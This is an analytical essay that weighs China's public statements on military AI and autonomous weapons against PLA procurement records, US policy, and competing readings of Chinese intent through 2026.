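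China also publicly displays its unmanned systems. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the country's September 2025 military parade featured ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. During the Golden Dragon exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. A parade reveals almost nothing about how much a machine does by itself, and a person operated the robot dog.

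The PLA's main reason to go further is that communications will probably fail in a war over Taiwan. A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, lists poor communications among the PLA's hardest problems there, along with city fighting and heavy early casualties. FDD (2026) describes armed or scouting "robotic wolves" as central to the PLA's answer. In 2021, CSET suggested that the PLA might turn to semi-autonomous or fully autonomous systems because its networks were vulnerable. PLA-linked researchers have since studied lethal swarms for urban warfare that would need minimal human oversight, according to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, which summarises an article in The Diplomat. This research doesn't break China's promise, though fielding such a swarm might.

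The PLA's most likely existing breach of China's statements involves an old type of weapon, the anti-radar drone. In the 1990s China bought Harpy drones, which operators cannot call back after launch, and in 2017 the PLA paraded an anti-radar drone of its own. If the PLA still has weapons like these and can't stop them after launch, they are hard to reconcile with the 2021 request on suspension, which China has since dropped. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Harpy arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon too, so China would not be the only country whose definitions cover weapons that armies have had for decades.

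### Language models at headquarters

The PLA is clearly interested in commercial language models. A Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated it was using DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters couldn't verify all of Jamestown's tenders. The Defence Ministry and DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters's questions. Reuters, Jamestown and CSET all read the PLA's procurement notices, so their findings overlap and aren't three independent confirmations.

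The PLA wants the models for many tasks. One unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another had asked in March for a cyber training range for practising "intelligent attack". Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. Reuters described a vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself.

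The Defence Ministry's March 2026 warning about AI in war decisions is more relevant here than the 2021 clause on weapons. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values decision-support software partly because it doubts its own officers' judgment. If senior commanders trust the software more than they trust the officer using it, that officer will find it hard to overrule a recommendation. The PLA could still truthfully say that the officer was formally in control.

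The same distrust could also strengthen human control. Party leaders who worry about officers acting on their own authority have reason to worry about machines too, and may insist on approving important attacks themselves. Procurement notices can't show which of these is happening, because that depends on orders and habits inside headquarters.

### Catching up, or getting ahead?

McFaul and Bresnick say China's leaders believe that AI could help the PLA narrow the gap with American forces or even surpass them. Doing either would not necessarily breach the clause on "absolute" advantage. CSET reported in its 2021 study that the PLA saw the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a model to copy.

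The PLA's requests for help finding submarines are the hardest to reconcile with China's statements. The PLA asked for AI to recognise submarines by their sound, map the underwater temperatures that bend sonar signals, and help torpedoes home in on targets. It probably wants most of this for fighting American attack submarines near Taiwan. But the United States relies on other submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a country that could reliably find those would have the kind of advantage China says nobody should seek. China is very far from being able to do that across whole oceans, and much of the data would also help fishing fleets and weather forecasters.

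Translation can make the requests sound more aggressive than they are. Probasco and colleagues found several about "targets" in space, but caution that the Chinese word, *mubiao*, can mean any object that a sensor detects. Some of these requests may be for ways to watch satellites rather than attack them.

The notices also undercut China's complaint that Washington is "overstretching" national security to put up technology barriers, because they show that the PLA does want the restricted chips for military research. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick, who support tighter controls, say they have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023, but they admit that they can't tell from the notices how many such chips the PLA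 uses.

### Premature use, testing and training

China hasn't fought a war since its border conflict with Vietnam, which began in 1979 and continued on and off through the 1980s. It has therefore had little chance to break its promise not to use military AI prematurely, at least in combat, and deserves little credit for its restraint so far. The United States has used AI in operations against Iran, so observers can ask whether that AI was ready, which they can't yet do for the PLA.

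The short deadlines could reflect either haste or experimentation. An army that expects a working product in three months won't have time to test it under many conditions. But armies also build prototypes to find out what doesn't work, and failure does much less harm in a small trial than in a war. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has low expectations for many of these projects. The deadlines would be evidence of premature use only if the products went straight from delivery to combat units.

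The PLA does have general rules on testing. Regulations that Xi signed as chairman of the Central Military Commission took effect in February 2022, and state media said they covered both performance tests and trials in realistic conditions. China released only a summary, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulations treat software that keeps learning differently from other equipment. One request in the CSET set included three benchmark datasets for checking deepfake detectors, which suggests that at least some units want to measure how well AI works. There is less evidence about training. The 2021 CNA summary of PLA Daily described plans to teach officers to command with AI, but those plans don't show how many officers have been taught or what they learned.

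### The deepfake requests

The clearest conflict between China's statements and the PLA's requests concerns propaganda. Xi's 2023 initiative opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. Within two years of the initiative, according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could then replace people's faces in videos and create synthetic scenes with voices. The PLA also requested portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. It asked for software to detect deepfakes too, which a library of fakes would help to train, but detection doesn't explain the request for portable equipment in Tibet.

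In China's defence, deceiving an enemy in wartime is lawful, and buying a tool isn't the same as using it. But the initiative contains no exception for wartime, and the system's ability to work in ten languages suggests that it is meant for foreign audiences. American forces have shown a similar interest. In 2023 The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command sought deepfake technology for influence operations.

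### What PLA authors write

PLA writings differ in authority, though foreign readers often treat any article by a Chinese officer as policy. The documents that bind the PLA, such as the outline for joint operations the Central Military Commission issued in 2020, are internal. Textbooks from the PLA's academies rank below these. They reflect official thinking but are not binding. Articles in journals and PLA Daily carry the least authority. Editors wouldn't print an attack on Party policy, but they do print articles by officers who disagree with one another about how to fight.

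The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military describes "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept. It involves using AI to find weak points in an enemy's forces and striking them quickly. An army that wants to strike before its enemy can react has a reason to shorten every step, including human approval, although the concept doesn't require removing people from the decision to attack.

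In 2024 CSET published a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The specialists who wrote them were less confident than the slogans about intelligentization suggest. They complained about scarce combat data, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of testing AI, and doubted that commanders could trust it. Some also feared that faster decisions would make a crisis harder to control. The articles are good evidence of what these specialists thought, because specialists writing for one another have little reason to reassure foreigners.

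In July 2025, PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, published an article warning that humanoid robots on the battlefield could kill people indiscriminately. The article called for research on the legal and ethical problems, and argued that such robots must obey people and limit their use of force. This is close to what China's diplomats say in Geneva. But the article also predicted that armies would use humanoid robots, and did not oppose it.

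PLA writers who want people in charge mostly give practical reasons: machines make mistakes, enemies can deceive them, and data from exercises is a poor guide to war. An army that keeps people in control because its machines are unreliable may stop once the machines improve, and AI has improved enormously since most of the articles in the 2024 review appeared. If PLA writers keep demanding human approval for attacks they believe machines could handle better, that will be much stronger evidence of restraint.

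### Whose rules can outsiders read?

The United States publishes its main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the UN's working description. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that senior officials review such weapons before development and again before fielding, in addition to the lawyers who check whether each weapon is lawful.

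No PLA equivalent seems to be public. One may well exist, since an army as bureaucratic as the PLA is unlikely to buy armed robots without rules for approving them.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What is an autonomous weapon? | The directive defines it | Diplomats have offered a definition in Geneva; whether the PLA uses it is unclear |
| Who approves one? | Senior officials, at two stages | Not public |
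| What must people be able to do? | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Keep the weapon under "human control" |
| How would outsiders learn of a change? | They could compare the old and new texts | They might not |

The American rules are more open than China's, but their central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is hardly more precise. Just Security points out that it has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that they had kept it flexible on purpose. The directive doesn't forbid any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but imposed no major new limits on development.

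Many armies don't publish rules like these, so China's silence would normally be weak evidence. It is slightly stronger evidence here because China has promised "policy transparency".

### American words and conduct

The United States has also asked other militaries to be careful while building autonomous weapons as fast as it can. On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid rewrite could cut testing short or limit commanders' judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have appeared in public, and on September 23 Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 reviews as current.

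In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require autonomous weapons to let people intervene or stop them, and to record how they select targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. Those requirements are more detailed than anything in China's papers. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, which fits badly with American calls for rigorous testing.

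Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in January 2026 to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first operational stage by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

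American targeting doctrine may be changing as well. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarises Western reporting on an internal Pentagon document. It says that under the revised doctrine people remain in charge of starting an action for now, but that in future systems AI would start it under human control. Russia has an obvious interest in this story, so the summary deserves caution.

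None of this clearly breaks the American rules, which allow autonomous weapons that pass review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces currently lack authority to deploy fully autonomous weapons for attack, although the Pentagon hasn't said so directly. Both governments promise human control in terms loose enough to allow most of what their militaries are building. More evidence of loosening rules comes from the United States partly because senators, reporters and companies can argue with the Pentagon in public. If the PLA relaxed its rules this year, outsiders would probably have to infer the change from its purchases.

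## How do analysts read the record, and which reading fits it best?

China's statements allow most of what outsiders can see the PLA building, so analysts can agree on the facts and still disagree about what China intends. Besides the restraint, positioning and hedging readings, some analysts favor an institutional reading, in which outsiders can learn little about the PLA from texts written by diplomats. Many analysts combine two or more of these four readings.

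### Restraint from fear of accidents

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed the Brookings Institution, led three rounds of unofficial talks on military AI in 2019 and 2020. Each published an essay about the talks in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unachievable and militarization "all but inevitable", but she worried about specific risks. For example, an enemy might contaminate the data used by a reconnaissance system, and commanders who trusted the system's reports might then move their forces needlessly.

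Fu also wanted rules on how armies collect, label and use training data. A year later, China's position paper asked states to restrict the military use of AI data but did not explain why. Her essay offers a likely explanation. If that explanation is right, at least one clause of the paper came from a discussion of real dangers.

Other Chinese specialists share these fears. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick's 2024 review of journal articles for CSET, specialists also worried that unreliable AI would kill civilians or fire on friendly troops. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many feared escalation could become nuclear. But specialists can have these fears and still want reliable AI weapons. Bresnick also told a Lawfare podcast that people in China fear the American lead is widening and hope that AI will eventually let them leapfrog the United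 States.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2025) describes China and the United States as caught in a security dilemma, in which each side arms out of fear of the other. Xiao wants them to rebuild trust in small steps and calls the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons "a valuable precedent". The account is one-sided, because nearly all the threatening acts it lists are American and it mentions China's military rise only as an American concern.

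Qi Haotian of Peking University is more critical of both governments. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi argues that the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma because each country also wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. Qi expects neither to make concessions first, but thinks shared dangers still give them a reason to cooperate, and that a hotline could start with a narrow task, such as checking whether an apparent AI malfunction is real and whether it is spreading.

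Some Western analysts also see a shared interest. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), write that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid unintended escalation and that "few other topics are so aligned". CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* treats the Lima agreement as a clue that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats had shaken China.

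The restraint reading is most convincing on nuclear war, where an accident would hurt China as much as anyone. It is weaker on conventional weapons, because fear of fast wars can also be a reason to give weapons more autonomy. A paper from the Stanley Center (2020), an American foundation, predicts that hypersonic missiles and swarms will bring "flash wars", in which letting intelligent systems fight each other "might be the only way out".

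### Positioning for influence or delay

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, supplied the best single piece of evidence for the positioning reading. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. Meanwhile, Chinese officials and scholars kept publicly calling for dialogue. Allen concluded that China was already getting the reputational benefits of those calls without the drawbacks of taking part.

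Allen also asked why Chinese arms companies were exporting weapons that they advertised as able to kill autonomously. Companies exaggerate in advertisements, so the PLA's refusals are the stronger evidence, though Allen doesn't report what reason the PLA gave for them. The two governments have since held talks on AI and agreed on a channel for incidents, but it is unclear whether PLA officers will be involved in it.

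In another version of this reading, China calls for limits in order to slow the United States. The American analyst Elsa Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, raised the possibility that China wanted to pressure democracies, where public opinion on "killer robots" matters more. She noted that the PLA has a concept of legal warfare, in which it uses law to discredit an opponent and restrict its actions.

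A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American think tank, takes this furthest. It argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make the United States comply.

China's record does not fit well with the theory that it wants a treaty it can cheat on while its rival obeys. A government with that plan would want a broad, binding treaty soon. China has instead proposed banning a class of weapons that may not exist, abstained when the General Assembly voted on moving towards negotiations, and said it will support a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature".

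The evidence better supports a milder claim, that Chinese strategists see AI as part of a contest for power. Zhu Qichao, a scholar at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, makes this case in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, which circulates in an unofficial translation. Zhu argues that AI redistributes power between states, that "hegemonic powers" use their lead in AI to strengthen their position, and that countries that depend on others' technology become more vulnerable. A government that believed this would want a say in the rules, but it could also sincerely want limits, since it would expect to suffer most without them.

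In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Beijing seeks to shape the agenda for governing both civilian and military AI. He said Washington also seeks to shape that agenda, and recommended that it keep doing so.

### Hedging through ambiguity

Kania's 2018 article is also the classic statement of the reading that China is hedging. China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in December 2016 but dropped that support in its April 2018 paper. Days later, its delegation called for a ban, but only on using the weapons. Kania described this as "strategic ambiguity" and an "apparent preference for optionality".

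She also compared the diplomats' definition with one in a 2011 PLA dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That definition does not require a weapon to be impossible to stop, to kill indiscriminately or to learn by itself, so the PLA could build one that falls outside the ban the diplomats had offered. Stokes similarly concluded six years later that China's ambiguous policy left it free to field autonomous weapons once the technology matured.

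His emphasis has changed since then. In 2024 he thought none of the PLA's lethal weapons had a meaningful degree of AI-enabled autonomy, and he proposed talks on a ranking of risks, on testing and on nuclear decisions. By May 2026 he and Remler were urging Trump to extend talks to conventional weapons, including what should happen if autonomous ships from different countries collide. They still called the Chinese military's AI ambitions "untested".

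*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), the most recent academic work, finds both ambiguity and sincerity in official, military and academic writing inside China. According to the study, Chinese writers use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security, but they also actively debate the ethics of military AI. In those debates, human control means control led by the Party, and each state's sovereignty counts for more than universal ethics.

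The nuclear policy specialist Tong Zhao came closest to predicting what China would do. At the start of 2024, he wrote in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* (Zhao 2024) that China resisted specific limits on its forces but might endorse broad principles, and that human oversight of nuclear decisions had considerable support in Chinese policy circles. Ten months later, Xi affirmed such oversight in Lima. A year after that, China abstained on the more demanding UN resolution about nuclear command systems.

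Zhao thought that once leaders had endorsed a principle, officials and experts could work out the details, and he did not present this approach as a trick. Experts have begun that work, but China's government has published no details of its own. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024), another report from that July, described an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that political relations had to stabilise before the two countries took on nuclear issues. China evidently made an exception when it agreed to a single sentence in Lima.

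Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommends a similar pattern. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) calls the Lima consensus a "clear red line" and suggests bringing in Britain, France and Russia. But Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is "unrealistic", and would rather deepen agreement on principles than rush into substantive military talks.

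### Diplomats who may not speak for the army

Allen's article also supports the institutional reading. He argued that China's Foreign Ministry can't speak for the PLA with the authority the US State Department has. Kania had warned of possible "daylight" between the diplomats and the PLA.

*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) instead traces the ambiguity to competing practices in China's economy, science, defence and diplomacy, each of which produces its own ideas about how much control people should keep. Diplomats, for instance, want rules, while engineers and companies want room to develop useful products. If that is right, China's position may be vague because nobody has reconciled these ideas, and analysts who call the vagueness strategic overestimate how deliberate it is.

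Zhao describes something similar in nuclear policy. He thinks Xi's centralised style of rule has sidelined experts and discouraged debate, so that even Chinese specialists are puzzled about the reasons for the nuclear build-up. He warns Americans against assuming that it follows a careful plan. He was not writing about AI weapons, but Xi commands the same military in both cases.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Metcalf (2022) found only a handful of even somewhat authoritative PLA sources on the ethics of military AI. Stokes thought PLA commanders might distrust opaque software, while Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people. He found it unclear which of these opposing pressures on the PLA would prevail.

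The institutional reading best fits the papers that diplomats submit in Geneva. It fits Lima poorly, because Xi can commit the PLA if he chooses. It also doesn't easily explain why the Defence Ministry's spokesman said in March 2026 that military AI should be human-led, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*. Diplomats make the same demand, so any gap between them and the military is not in public policy.

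### What each reading would have predicted

In the table, "yes" means that someone who held the reading would have expected the item, "no" means that they would have been surprised by it, and "open" means that the reading gives no clear prediction. The entries are judgments, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

| Item | Restraint | Positioning | Hedging | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
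| Narrow list of features for banned weapons, 2018 and 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Repeated calls for human control since 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request for suspension "at any time" gone by 2025 | No | Open | Yes | Open |
| One sentence on armies in the 2023 initiative | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsed the call to action in The Hague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stayed out of the Political Declaration | Open | Yes | Yes | Open |
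| Declined the Seoul and A Coruña texts | Open | Open | Yes | Open |
| Abstained on autonomous weapons, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Open |
| PLA refused talks with the Pentagon on AI | No | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Refused to affirm human control of nuclear decisions, summer 2024 | No | Open | Yes | Open |
| Affirmed it in Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Abstained on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Open |
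| Defence Ministry warned about AI in war decisions, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| PLA sought AI for targeting, swarms and headquarters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China's calls for human control, its endorsement in The Hague and the PLA's purchases fit every reading, so none of them helps much in choosing between the readings. People often cite the first two as evidence of restraint and the third as evidence of hypocrisy.

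The hedging reading has the most "yes" entries, eleven out of fourteen, but that count overstates its success. A single preference for avoiding commitments would produce most of those items, so they aren't eleven separate confirmations. Hedging is also the easiest reading to satisfy, because vague promises and cautious refusals both fit it, and both are common in diplomacy.

The most useful comparison is between China's affirmation in Lima and its abstention a year later on the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, because both concerned nearly the same subject. A government that mainly feared accidents should have supported both, and so should one that mainly wanted credit, particularly when most countries were voting for the resolution. A government that was hedging should have avoided the Lima affirmation, which names a particular decision.

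A small change to the hedging reading accounts for both acts. China may be willing to give up options it doesn't want, such as letting a computer decide to launch nuclear missiles, while keeping those it might want later. This selective hedging also fits the narrow ban on autonomous weapons and the silence about when a supervisor counts as being in control. It fits the record better than any of the four readings in its simple form. But analysts can make almost any theory fit by adding exceptions after the event, so the revised reading deserves confidence only if it also predicts what China does next.

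The United States follows a similar pattern. It supports human judgment over the use of force in terms that don't rule out any particular weapon, and it voted against the same resolution on nuclear command. Kania found it "hardly surprising" in 2018 that major militaries hesitated to limit a technology they expected to matter. Hedging therefore does little to distinguish China from other great powers.

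### Errors of inference

Analysts can be too quick to treat a refusal as proof of bad faith. When Biden and Xi failed to agree on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2023, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI. A year later, China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier failure that China wanted to give machines that control.

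Retired Chinese officers may have made the same mistake about the United States. According to an analyst writing for CNAS (2022), they saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith attempt to get round negotiations on autonomous weapons. American officials did oppose a treaty, but that doesn't show they wrote the principles to get round negotiations.

Agreement does not prove good faith. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders, including Xi's in Lima. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to welcome such statements. They do show that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about the risks in public, but officials repeat each other, so a long list is not much stronger evidence than a short one. In 2015,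 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Stokes and Remler cite that agreement as an example of China's poor record of compliance.

Translation causes subtler problems. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly every task. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises an analysis that relied heavily on the phrase in policy documents without addressing its ambiguity. A reader who picks the wrong meaning could mistake a plan to use general-purpose AI in factories for a plan to build artificial general intelligence.

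Zhu's article could mislead in a similar way. In the English version, security decision-making is moving from "anthropocentrism" towards "human-machine collaborative symbiosis", which sounds like a PLA scholar giving up on human control, but the next sentences describe a system with "human supervision" as one of its layers. Chinese labels alone also don't show how much a weapon decides for itself. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons described or advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

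Treating China as one actor can make a coincidence look like a plan. On the day in April 2018 when Chinese diplomats called in Geneva for a ban on autonomous weapons, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania reasonably used the contrast to argue that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop the weapons. But inferring that someone in Beijing arranged both would be a mistake, because the contest's organisers had no obvious reason to consider the diplomats' schedule. It would also be a mistake to dismiss everything the diplomats say, because they, like the air force, answer to Xi.

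Analysts often hold rivals to a stricter standard than allies. Zhao observes that the United States considers its own option to use nuclear weapons first more legitimate than China's, partly because it sees authoritarian governments as more reckless and less bound by norms. Chinese officials see this as hegemony. On autonomous weapons, the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticises China for revealing very little about how it reviews new weapons, but adds that China's approach is "not unlike that of other major powers".

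Judging China and Western governments by different standards can be fair if evidence supports the difference. The absence of reported American breaches is stronger evidence of compliance than the absence of reported Chinese ones, because reporters and senators would be looking for American breaches. That difference in scrutiny doesn't excuse public acts, such as the British and French votes against the resolution on nuclear command.

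### Compatible readings and what they predict

The institutional reading is compatible with all the others because it concerns how much the diplomats' texts reveal, not what China's leaders want. China could want restraint on nuclear weapons while hedging on drones. It could also hedge about its own weapons while seeking influence over the rules, and vague texts help with both. The real conflict is between the restraint reading and the claim that China intends to cheat, since a government can't sincerely want a limit it plans to break.

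The readings differ more clearly in what they imply for 2027 and 2028, when the CCW's experts are due to produce a text on autonomous weapons. If the restraint reading is right, we would expect China to widen its list of banned weapons, repeat the Lima sentence with Trump and let PLA officers join the talks on AI incidents. None of these steps would require China to disarm alone.

If the positioning reading is right, China should put forward more texts of its own, perhaps including a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and criticise the United States whenever it votes no. If China's main aim is instead to slow a stronger rival, its interest in limits should fade as the PLA catches up, and the phrase "absolute military advantage" should disappear from China's papers.

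If China is hedging, we would expect it to find a new reason to wait now that governments have agreed on a working definition of these weapons. We would also expect it to support an instrument whose binding part bans almost nothing, and to leave human control undefined. More precisely, if the hedging is selective, we would expect China to accept further specific limits only on things the PLA does not want to do. A pledge never to let AI start a nuclear war would fit this reading, but a pledge to give up anti-radar drones that operators cannot recall would count heavily against it.

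The institutional reading predicts that the PLA will carry on much as before, whatever the diplomats accept in Geneva. On this reading, its purchases would not change after a new Chinese statement, and its officers would stay away from the incident channel or attend without authority to answer questions. SCMP's *China, US see risks AI systems can bring* quoted Qiao-Franco in late 2023 as doubting that China and the US could go beyond what governments had already agreed internationally. The Lima sentence went slightly further within a year, so forecasts in this field, including the forecast that nothing will change, should be treated with some caution.
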